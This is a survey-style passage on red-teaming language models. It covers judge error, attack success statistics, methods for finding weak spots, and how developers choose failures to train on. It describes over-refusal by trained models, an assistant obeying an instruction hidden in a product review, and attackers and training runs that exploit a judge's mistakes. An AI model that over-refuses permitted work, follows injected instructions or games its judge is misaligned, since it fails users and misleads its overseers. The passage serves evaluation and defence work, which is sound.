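One person assigned the human labels using a stated rule, and a different rule would have changed some of them. The table therefore measures agreement with that rule rather than with the truth. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their rule, choose a judge that fits it and check the judge on a small labelled sample. They also recommend reporting the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, and considering more than one judge when comparing models or attacks.

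### When failures are rare

Suppose a target model gives 10,000 responses and 1% of them are harmful. The judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **585** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

This judge classifies 95% of all responses correctly, yet only 90 of the 585 it flags, or 15%, are real failures. There are so many harmless responses that a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are failures to find. If 20% of the responses were harmful, the same judge would flag 2,200, and 82% of those would be real failures. A judge that worked well on a bad model can therefore become unreliable once repairs have made failures rare.

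The effect of training on all 585 examples depends on what replaces the flagged responses. If the developer replaces each one with a refusal, 495 of the examples train the model to refuse when its answer was fine, which will probably cause over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests also begin to refuse harmless ones that resemble them, so over-refusal can occur even when every label is correct. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the refusal statement itself was one cause of false refusals, and that training only on the explanation of why a request is harmful reduced them.

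If the judge flags refusals that mention bombs, as OpenAI Moderation did, training the model *away* from flagged responses would teach it to refuse dangerous requests less often. Either way, the 10 failures the judge missed stay out of the training data.

A person could check the 585 flagged responses in much less time than all 10,000. That would remove the false alarms, but the person would also have to check a sample of the unflagged responses to find missed failures.

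If the developer only wants the overall failure rate, a formula can correct for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%.

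In practice, the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from a labelled sample, and small mistakes in those estimates matter when failures are rare. Estimating specificity at 94.5% instead of 95% would change the corrected failure rate from 1% to 0.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction agents' errors found only about a fifth of the error patterns. A failure rate of zero from such a judge is weak evidence about the true rate.

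### How an attacker learns the judge's mistakes

The calculation above assumes that the judge's errors occur by chance, but an attack algorithm selects for responses with high scores, whether or not they are harmful. Reinforcement learning rewards a harmless response that the judge mistakenly scores as harmful just as it rewards a real success, which is how Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker learned to request harmless code.

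Even an attacker that learns nothing can benefit from the judge's errors by trying many times. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 20 attempts at a goal will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. If a goal counts as achieved when any attempt is flagged, a model that never fails could have a measured attack success rate of 64%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in real attacks. The researchers compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often little better than chance. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the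 share of its flagged responses that were really harmful.

The "little better than chance" result applies only to hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Wan and colleagues included those refusals, which helps explain why their best judge agreed much more closely with the human labels (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

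A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about the responses to some requests and still wrong. *REPRO* (2026), an automated attack method, achieved 100% of its goals according to the judge that guided its search. When the researchers re-scored the successful attacks by the rules of two public benchmarks, the result was again 100%, but they note that this check cannot limit the number of false positives. If both scorers share a mistake, the search will have collected responses that exploit it. A stronger check would use people, or a judge that played no part in the search and has been tested against human judgments.

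The same thing can happen when the target model is trained to satisfy a judge. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three expected if the two judges' errors were independent.

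Lee and colleagues then used Jev's score as a reward. When the reward was the probability itself, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, as measured by a separate classifier. In most runs it fell more slowly than the harm Jev detected, so it made up a larger share of the harm that remained. When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict instead, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. Other language-model judges, including frontier models, caught at most one of ten confident misses that people had identified.

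### When nobody has defined the failure

In the cases described so far, the judge has had some idea of what a failure looks like. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that red-teaming adds little if a developer can already recognise failures efficiently, because the developer could filter the model's answers the same way. They designed a three-step method for red teams that start with only a general idea of what might go wrong.

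1. **Explore.** The red team collects many outputs from the target model, groups similar ones by their embeddings and samples evenly from the groups, so that people see a wide range of what the model writes.
2. **Establish.** People read the sample, decide which labels they need and apply them. The red team trains five classifiers on these labels to act together as the judge.
3. **Exploit.** The red team uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, with the judge's score as the reward and a bonus for varied prompts.

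The researchers first used the method to look for toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An existing toxicity classifier replaced the human labellers. It rated fewer than 1% of GPT-2-xl's ordinary sentences as toxic, but 31% of the model's responses to the trained attacker. Without the variety bonus, the attacker wrote little except "would" and "you" and got no toxic responses.

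In the second experiment, the researchers looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3. Deciding what counted as false was harder because many of the model's statements were opinions, too vague to check or too obscure for most people to know. The researchers therefore added the label "neither" to "true" and "false". People labelled 20,000 statements using common knowledge, marking 60% as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. Two people labelled each statement, and they agreed 60.5% of the time.

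For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained a judge on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and another on labels that ChatGPT gave to the same 20,000 statements. They then trained attackers against each judge.

| Source of the judge's labels | Marked false before the attack | Marked false under attack | What the attacks produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 74% | Claims about US politics, often garbled |
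| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, with no tendency to be false |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense |

Each of the three attackers succeeded according to its own judge, but two had only learned to exploit their judges' mistakes. The CREAK judge had no "neither" label, so it had to label an insult either true or false. The ChatGPT judge had a "neither" label, but its labels matched human labels only 54% of the time.

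Tests on ordinary statements would not have predicted this result. On held-out examples from their own datasets, the CREAK judge recognised 75% of the false statements, the ChatGPT judge 63%, and the judge trained on human labels only 44%. The 74% figure for the judge trained on human labels also overstates the result, because it comes from that judge's own classifications and some of the example responses are too incoherent to be true or false. The experiment is stronger evidence for labelling the target model's own outputs than for the claim that the attack found thousands of real falsehoods.

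### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of how often a given kind of attack, aimed at a given range of goals, would cause a real failure. That estimate can change with the number of attempts, the goals or the judge, even when the model stays the same.

In a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 31% of goals against Llama 2 13B-chat, and a new method that varied the randomness of the model's answers succeeded on 89%. But the study sampled one response per goal for GCG and 392 for the new method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

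When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of attempts, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most levels of randomness, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random. The second figure can rise while the first stays the same. If attempts always succeed on 20 of 100 goals and never on the other 80, the success rate is 20% whether each goal gets one attempt or ten. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success on any of the 100 goals, the rate is still 20% for one attempt, but the chance of at least one success in ten is about 89%.

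Success that comes from repeated attempts can be mistaken for the effect of a clever attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods and reported that the best achieved 88% of its goals on Llama 2 7B-chat, with about 50 attempts at each goal. Plain requests, with no jailbreak, succeeded 31% of the time when tried once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at high randomness and reached 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat repeated plain requests.

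The choice of requests can matter as much. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy at the time. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In the example responses they examined, Llama 3 refused only the clear violation. If every response except a refusal counts as a failure, the attack success rate would be 90% on all ten requests but 0% on the one the policy clearly forbids.

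Judge errors can also make equally safe models look different. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. It catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but for the second model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge changed which model had the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

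These objections apply when a developer compares attack success rates before and after a repair, but not when red-teaming only looks for examples, since a confirmed failure is real however many attempts it took to find. For the comparison, the goals and the number of attempts have to stay the same. The developer also needs to check the judge against human labels on both versions of the model, because the retrained model may write in a style that the judge scores differently.

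## How do separate failures reveal a weak spot?

A confirmed failure shows that the target model can go wrong on one input. A weak spot is a kind of input on which the model fails more often than on others. To find one, a developer needs to know how many inputs of each kind the attacker tried, including those the model handled well, which a list of failures leaves out.

### Failure counts and failure rates

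Suppose a red team asks a shop's assistant about two topics and checks the answers against the shop's written rules.

| Topic | Attempts | Wrong answers | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 400 | 40 | 10% | 7% to 13% |
| Warranties | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

The assistant is worse at warranties than at refunds, even though refunds account for 40 of the 48 failures. There are more refund failures because the red team made 20 times as many attempts on refunds as on warranties. Someone who reads only the list of failures would probably try to repair the refund answers first.

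The 95% interval is the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n attempts, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the warranty rate precisely, but even the lower end of its interval is well above the upper end of the interval for refunds.

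The formula assumes the attempts are independent. Attack algorithms often build new prompts from ones that worked, so 400 attempts may be small variations on a few tricks, in which case the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The red team may also have used its best trick only on warranties. Trying the same tricks equally often on both topics would give a fairer comparison.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) uses two numbers to describe a group. *Coverage* is the group's share of all the model's errors, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. Refunds have a coverage of 83% and an error ratio of 0.11, while warranties have 17% and 0.67. In red-teaming, coverage depends heavily on where the attacker looked. It is a better measure of harm to users if the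 test inputs resemble what users ask.

Published breakdowns of failures often give only each category's share of the total. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 unsupported claims by AI meeting assistants into categories. Attributing a remark to the wrong speaker makes up 19.5% of the failures found in GPT-4.1-mini and 10.7% of those found in GPT-5.2-chat. GPT-4.1-mini may confuse speakers more often, but its share would also be larger if it made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

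Rates can mislead too if a developer compares many groups and looks only at the worst. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on every topic, and a red team makes 20 attempts on each of 100 topics. By chance, about four topics will show a failure rate of 25% or more. Most of these apparent weak spots would disappear if the red team retested those topics with new inputs.

### Three ways to group failures

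With a *fixed taxonomy*, someone defines the categories in advance and sorts every input into one. This makes it easy to compare failure rates between models, but a category's average can hide large differences within it. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a public set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the problems that required counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required using trigonometry to analyse a shape.

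Grouping failures by outcome can also combine failures that need different repairs. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that finish a task without producing the required file. One agent may have stopped before trying to save its work, while another may have tried and failed.

*Clustering* needs no categories in advance. A program turns each input into an embedding and groups the embeddings that lie close together. However, inputs about the same subject can cause different mistakes. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore add a description of the error to each prompt before computing its embedding. In *Targeted Data Generation*, He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) found that general-purpose embeddings scattered a model's errors almost randomly across clusters. When they instead used the target model's internal representation of each input, most of the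 errors fell into a few clusters.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups inputs by which models pass and fail them, ignoring what the inputs mean. The groups therefore reflect how models behave, but the method requires results from many models, and a developer may not be able to name anything the inputs in a group have in common.

The third approach is to show a language model the failures and ask it to describe what they share. The description is easy to read, but it may also fit many successes. Stringham and colleagues tested whether such methods could rediscover groups of questions they already knew to be weak spots. Simply prompting a model with the failures came close, while a method that clustered embeddings and then described the clusters did not.

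### Testing a description on new inputs

The refund record in the first section suggested a possible weak spot, which is that the shop's assistant gives in whenever a customer cites an authority it cannot check. To test this, a red-teamer could write different requests that still cite such an authority, for example by having a customer say that the manager approved a longer warranty. The red-teamer would also send the same requests without the claim. If the assistant fails mainly when the claim is present, this is probably the weak spot.

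Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent automates part of this for AI agents. After a failure, a language model proposes a cause and writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. For instance, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts at least three siblings. If the error recurs in two-thirds or more of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If it never recurs, the problem was probably specific to the original task.

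The researchers collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and agent software, and grouped them under 536 descriptions. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but each covers no more than 2.3 failures on average, so many may be too narrow to guide a large repair.

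ProbeLLM uses correct answers to find where a weak spot ends. It pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar inputs that the model answered correctly, and shows these pairs to the language model that writes the description. If the assistant mishandles warranties longer than a year but not shorter ones, the pairs should show that "problems with warranties" is too broad a description.

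### AutoDetect: searching for wrong answers

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDetect*, had GPT-4 look for weak spots in other models' instruction-following, mathematics and Python coding. GPT-4 filled three roles. The *Examiner* divided each task into categories and smaller test points, the *Questioner* wrote the questions, and the *Assessor* looked for gaps in the list of test points. The search worked as follows:

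1. The Questioner wrote five questions for a test point.
2. The target model answered them, and GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10 against a reference answer that it had written itself. A score of 3 or less counted as a failure.
3. The Questioner looked at earlier questions and their scores, then wrote a new question that it expected to score low. It repeated this step ten times.
4. The Assessor read the low-scoring answers and could suggest a new test point, which the Examiner accepted or rejected.

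GPT-3.5-turbo failed on 25.5% of the instruction-following questions, 50.2% of the mathematics questions and 32.5% of the coding questions. These rates are much higher than a user would normally see, because the questions came from a search for hard ones. The breakdown by category is more useful than these rates. Models that scored above 90% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, made mistakes in simple geometry. Mistral Large, for example, gave the largest angle of a triangle with sides of 7, 24 and 25 as about 82.8 degrees, when it is 90 degrees.

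Three people checked a sample of 150 questions. They agreed with 88.7% of GPT-4's verdicts and judged 87.3% of its reference answers correct. They considered 98% of the questions reasonable, but some were flawed. One published example asks for a function that turns a Python set into a list in the set's original order, even though Python sets have no order.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the target models on about 1,000 of the questions with GPT-4's reference answers. They tested the models on public benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and coding (HumanEval). The table shows accuracy before and after training for three of the six models.

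| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 32.3% → 42.5% | 18.9% → 25.9% | 2.5% → 4.7% | 13.4% → 18.7% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 51.2% → 54.3% | 42.9% → 54.8% | 4.5% → 12.6% | 32.9% → 40.9% |
| Llama3-70b-Instruct | 76.9% → 79.1% | 92.2% → 92.4% | 42.3% → 46.9% | 79.3% → 81.1% |

The strongest model gained the least. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gain of 1.8 percentage points there means three more correct solutions.

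Some of the improvement would probably have come from any extra training. When the researchers trained Llama2-7b-Chat on questions from Self-Instruct, a method that generates new tasks without looking for weaknesses, its IFEval score rose to 35.7%. AutoDetect's questions raised it to 42.5%. Training the model on its own failures also helped more than training it on GPT-3.5-turbo's failures, which suggests that the two models had different weak spots.

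Another search method, OPRO, made Llama2-7b-Chat fail on 72.9% of instruction-following questions, compared with 56.8% for AutoDetect. But training on OPRO's questions raised the IFEval score to only 34.8%. Cheng and colleagues explain that this training helped less because OPRO kept exploiting the same few weaknesses.

AutoDetect also needs a judge that is better than the target model, and GPT-4 could not judge today's strongest models. Huang and colleagues retested AutoDetect for ProbeLLM, using GPT-5.2 to write the questions. They reported that 60.9% of the failures AutoDetect found in Llama 3.1 8B were "noise" that didn't belong to any cluster, compared with 37.0% for ProbeLLM. Many of the failures AutoDetect found may therefore be isolated mistakes or bad questions.

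### EvalTree: finding weak groups in a benchmark

Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree starts from the target model's results on a benchmark, which include successes as well as failures. It arranges the questions in a *capability tree*, with the whole benchmark at the root and increasingly specific skills further down.

1. A language model reads each question and its solution, and writes a short phrase for the skill required.
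2. A program turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into between 2 and 10 groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, and so on.
4. Starting from the smallest groups, a language model summarises the skills in each group to give it a description.

EvalTree then calculates the model's accuracy for every group, or *node*, and searches from the root down for nodes where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40% and the model answers 30 of a node's 100 questions correctly. If its true accuracy were 40%, it would get 30 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time, so the node passes the test for weakness. With 3 correct answers out of 10, the accuracy is still 30%, but a result that low would occur 38% of the time, so the node doesn't pass.

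EvalTree reports a node that passes only if every group directly below it with at least 20 questions also passes. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree skips "algebra" and continues down the tree, where it may report "abstract algebra" as the weakness.

To check whether EvalTree finds real weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues invented test results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. One was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the solutions of a polynomial equation to its coefficients. EvalTree's description named the formulas, but QualEval, which sorts questions into a single layer of categories, reported a general weakness in solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations. A developer who relied on QualEval's description would probably spend much of the training on equations the model could already solve.

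#### Training on the weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues set the threshold at 40% and found nine weaknesses in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH. They found five in DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. For each new training question, they picked one of the weaknesses at random and had GPT-4o mini write a question about it, using five questions from that weakness's node as examples. GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers. In the comparison method, GPT-4o mini received only a general description of the benchmark, such as "general mathematical reasoning". Each method produced 128 training examples.

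The targeted examples raised accuracy on held-out questions from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH and from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000. The MATH gain was 2.5 times the gain from the generic examples, which was about 1.5 percentage points. EvalTree's examples also helped more than those based on weaknesses from QualEval or from TextDiff, which asks a language model to compare failures with successes.

This is fairly strong evidence that targeting helps when training data is limited, because every method used the same number of examples and the researchers repeated the training five times. But they measured accuracy on the whole benchmark, so the result doesn't show how much the model improved on the nine weak skills. Building the tree with a different clustering algorithm gave about the same result on MATH (52.9%) but a lower one on DS-1000 (33.4%).

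#### Do weak groups stay weak?

EvalTree runs its test on many nodes without correcting for the chance that some will pass by luck. Zeng and colleagues still found that models' accuracy on held-out questions from weak nodes generally stayed below the threshold. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, which also required the weak groups to keep the same order from worst to best. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks, using half the questions to find the groups and the other half to check them.

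The order of EvalTree's groups often changed. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the correlation between the two orders ranged from −0.87 to 0.42 across the five models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was higher on DROP, a reading test, at 0.5 to 1. Some of these correlations may be based on only a few groups, which would make them imprecise. Still, they suggest that a developer should use new questions to confirm which group is worst before choosing what to repair first.

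Chen and colleagues' own method, TIDE, had correlations between 0.70 and 1 on all four benchmarks. It also builds a tree, but it uses the model's results to decide where to divide the questions. A language model proposes several rules for splitting a group, and TIDE favours those that separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. For a single model, it measures this as

gain = variance before the split − average variance after the split

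If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the variance in correctness is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule that splits the questions into 50 with 90% accuracy and 50 with 10% accuracy reduces the average variance to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. There is no gain if accuracy is 50% in both halves, even if the categories seem sensible.

A group can also keep scoring poorly because the judge is wrong. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a group of questions about ethical and sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and when one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 was losing votes for refusing, so changing it to win those votes would have made it worse.

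### Choosing groups that more data can help

Even a real weak spot may be a poor target for training. The model may be unable to learn the skill from a few more examples, or learning it may make the model worse at something else. He and colleagues proposed a trial run to find out before paying people to label new data.

They start with a model M and divide a set of validation questions into clusters. For each cluster with many errors, they add part of its questions to the original training data and train a new model, M′. They then calculate two numbers:

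generalisation = accuracy of M′ on the rest of the cluster − accuracy of M on the same questions

interference = accuracy of M on all validation questions − accuracy of M′ on the same questions

A good target has high generalisation and low interference. If M′ improves from 60% to 66% on the rest of the cluster and falls from 93% to 92.9% overall, generalisation is 6 percentage points and interference is 0.1.

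He and colleagues tried this with older, smaller language models on three tasks. One task was to decide whether two Quora questions were duplicates, and every way of clustering led to high interference on it. The labels turned out to be inconsistent. People had marked "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?". More data would not have fixed this, so the researchers left the task out of the next stage.

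On the other two tasks, GPT-3 wrote new examples similar to those in the weakest clusters, and 12 people labelled them. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive. Training on the new data raised average accuracy on the two chosen clusters from 81.5% to 83.0%, and overall accuracy from 93.8% to 94.3%. The other task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one of its weak clusters, the model treated suspicions as facts. For example, when told that many Americans suspected Communists of infiltrating Washington, it concluded that Communists had done so. Average accuracy on the ten chosen clusters rose from 60.6% to 64.9%, while overall accuracy barely changed (93.5% to 93.6%).

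Seven of those ten clusters improved and three stayed the same. The repairs also affected each other. One cluster rose from 54.8% to 67.7% when the researchers trained the model only on that cluster's new examples, but to 61.3% when they trained it on the examples for all ten. Another did not improve after training on its own examples but gained 7.4 percentage points from the combined set. The trial run tests each cluster separately, so it cannot predict these effects.

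## Which failures are chosen for correction, and what replaces them?

A red team often finds more failures than a developer can usefully train on, so someone has to choose among them. Each chosen failure then needs a better response.

### Rules for choosing failures

Failures should be identified reliably, because training on a good answer mislabeled as a failure teaches the model to avoid it. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used three safety classifiers and counted a response as harmful only if at least two flagged it. However, classifiers can make the same mistakes.

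Gupta and colleagues also measured how often each failure recurs. They drew 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests. The model never failed on 2,607 of the requests, always failed on 5 and sometimes failed on the other 2,388. Of those 2,388 requests, 31% caused a failure less than 5% of the time. A tester who sampled only one response to such a request would probably see no failure. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats repeated, varied sampling of one request as a way to find rare failures.

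Severity is harder to measure. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level afterwards but not lower it. A rating can go out of date. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw.

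A developer also needs to know how often a failure is likely to happen in real use. Logs of real conversations are better evidence of this than red-teaming records. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for prompts meant to get around a model's rules. They found 16,854 such prompts, with about six tricks in each.

Novelty matters too, since one more example of a mistake that is already in the training data probably adds little.

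### Ten records ranked in two ways

Suppose the shop from earlier has ten recorded failures and can correct only four. Staff rate the severity of each from 1 to 4 and use customer chats to estimate how many similar requests arrive each month. They also send each input to the assistant 20 times. They then multiply the monthly requests by the share of those 20 attempts that failed to get the expected number of failures a month.

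| Record | Failure | Severity | Requests a month | Failed repeats | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says a recalled heater is safe to use | 4 | 8 | 5 of 20 | 2 |
| 2 | Says it is safe to mix two cleaning products that give off toxic gas | 4 | 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 |
| 3 | Gives out another customer's address | 4 | 5 | 2 of 20 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Obeys an instruction hidden in a product review | 3 | 24 | 10 of 20 | 12 |
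| 5 | Gives the wrong warranty length for laptops | 2 | 300 | 10 of 20 | 150 |
| 6 | Insults a customer who swears | 2 | 50 | 6 of 20 | 15 |
| 7 | Promises a 90-day refund because "a member of staff agreed" | 2 | 900 | 8 of 20 | 360 |
| 8 | Promises it because "the manager agreed" | 2 | 700 | 8 of 20 | 280 |
| 9 | Promises it because "someone on the phone agreed" | 2 | 500 | 8 of 20 | 200 |
| 10 | Gives the wrong holiday opening hours | 1 | 1,200 | 12 of 20 | 720 |

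"Most severe first" selects records 1 to 4, and "most frequent first" selects records 7 to 10, so the two training sets share no records. If each correction works but fixes nothing else, the first set prevents about 16 of the 1,740 expected failures a month and the second prevents 1,560. But after training on the second set, the shop's assistant would still tell people a recalled heater is safe.

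The shop could combine the two rules by treating each level of severity as ten times worse than the one below. It would then multiply each record's expected failures by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on severity. Records 7 and 8 would score highest, at 3,600 and 2,800, followed by records 1 and 9 at 2,000 each. Three of the four corrections would now address the same refund trick.

The rules can also conflict in other ways. If the shop ignored failures that occurred only once in 20 repeats, it would drop record 2, even though that failure could poison someone.

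### Removing near-duplicates

Records 7 to 9 differ only in who supposedly agreed to the refund. If the shop treats them as one failure, the combined rule selects the refund trick, the heater, the laptop warranty and the hidden instruction.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a simple algorithm for automating this step, which repeatedly finds the two most similar examples in a dataset and removes one of them. The researchers used it on an attacker's training data to stop the attacker from relying on the most common jailbreak strategies. Jiang and colleagues grouped tricks by the similarity of their definitions, because different names can describe the same trick. This reduced 105,438 examples to 5,688 groups.

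Removing similar prompts may not be enough if one attack style produces many of the failures. An attacker can use the same role play to ask about 500 different crimes, and the prompts may look quite different. If that role play accounts for 9,000 of 10,000 recorded failures, it will also make up about 90% of a random sample. Limiting the number of examples per attack style would prevent this.

One kind of *outcome* can also dominate. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with a typical content-safety classifier may learn to provoke only profanity, even though the classifier detects other kinds of harm.

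### Where the better response comes from

A person who knows the policy can write a careful answer to a difficult request. But Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) estimate in *MART* that a typical red-teaming effort needs dozens to hundreds of people continuously writing prompts and responses.

The instructions that people receive also matter. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests.

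#### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues had a model correct its own responses instead. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests, and used the following procedure:

1. The model responds to a red-teaming prompt. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app (which it has made up).
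2. The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful in its response. It writes that using someone else's wifi is an invasion of privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content. It now advises against the idea and gives the same two reasons.
4. They repeat the critique and revision, each time choosing one of 16 written principles at random to guide the model.

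The researchers applied this to 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. They made four revisions for each prompt and used every revision as training data, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions sometimes removed more of it, but a preference model rated each successive revision as less helpful. Using more principles did not make the revisions less harmful.

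The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Skipping the critique made almost no difference for large models, but it made small models' revisions worse. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

#### Choosing from several responses

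If a model fails only some of the time, it can already produce a better response. In record 7, the assistant got the refund rule right in 12 of 20 repeats, and any of those 12 replies could replace the bad one. A judge can also score all the responses and pick the best. Gupta and colleagues chose one of the safe responses at random.

This method needs no writer or stronger model, and the replacement is in the target model's own style. However, it provides no replacement for inputs on which the model always fails. Gupta and colleagues dropped the five such requests, although they were the most reliable attacks in the set, and suggest that a stronger model could write safe responses to them.

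### MART: selecting data for two models

Ge and colleagues, mostly at Meta, combined these steps in MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming). The attacker and the target both started as a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters and some training in following instructions. The researchers wrote about 2,400 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, using roughly 1,700 for training and the rest for testing. Two existing reward models scored the target's answers from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.

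Each round works like this:

1. The attacker sees prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts, and the reward models score the answers.
3. If an answer's safety score is low, its prompt goes into the attacker's training data.
4. If an answer scores high enough on both safety and helpfulness, it goes into the target's training data along with its prompt. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best.
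5. Both models train on their new data.

Three examples from the study show the effect of the two thresholds.

| Request | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Used to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words that parents should avoid | Lists them | 0.02 | 0.61 | Attacker |
| A tweet based on a stereotype that everyone in San Francisco uses hard drugs | Refuses briefly | 0.91 | 0.27 | Neither |
| Questions to ask an accountant about skipping taxes | Says this is illegal and suggests questions about legal savings | 0.91 | 0.85 | Target |

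The helpfulness threshold keeps short refusals like the second answer out of the target's training data, even when they are safe.

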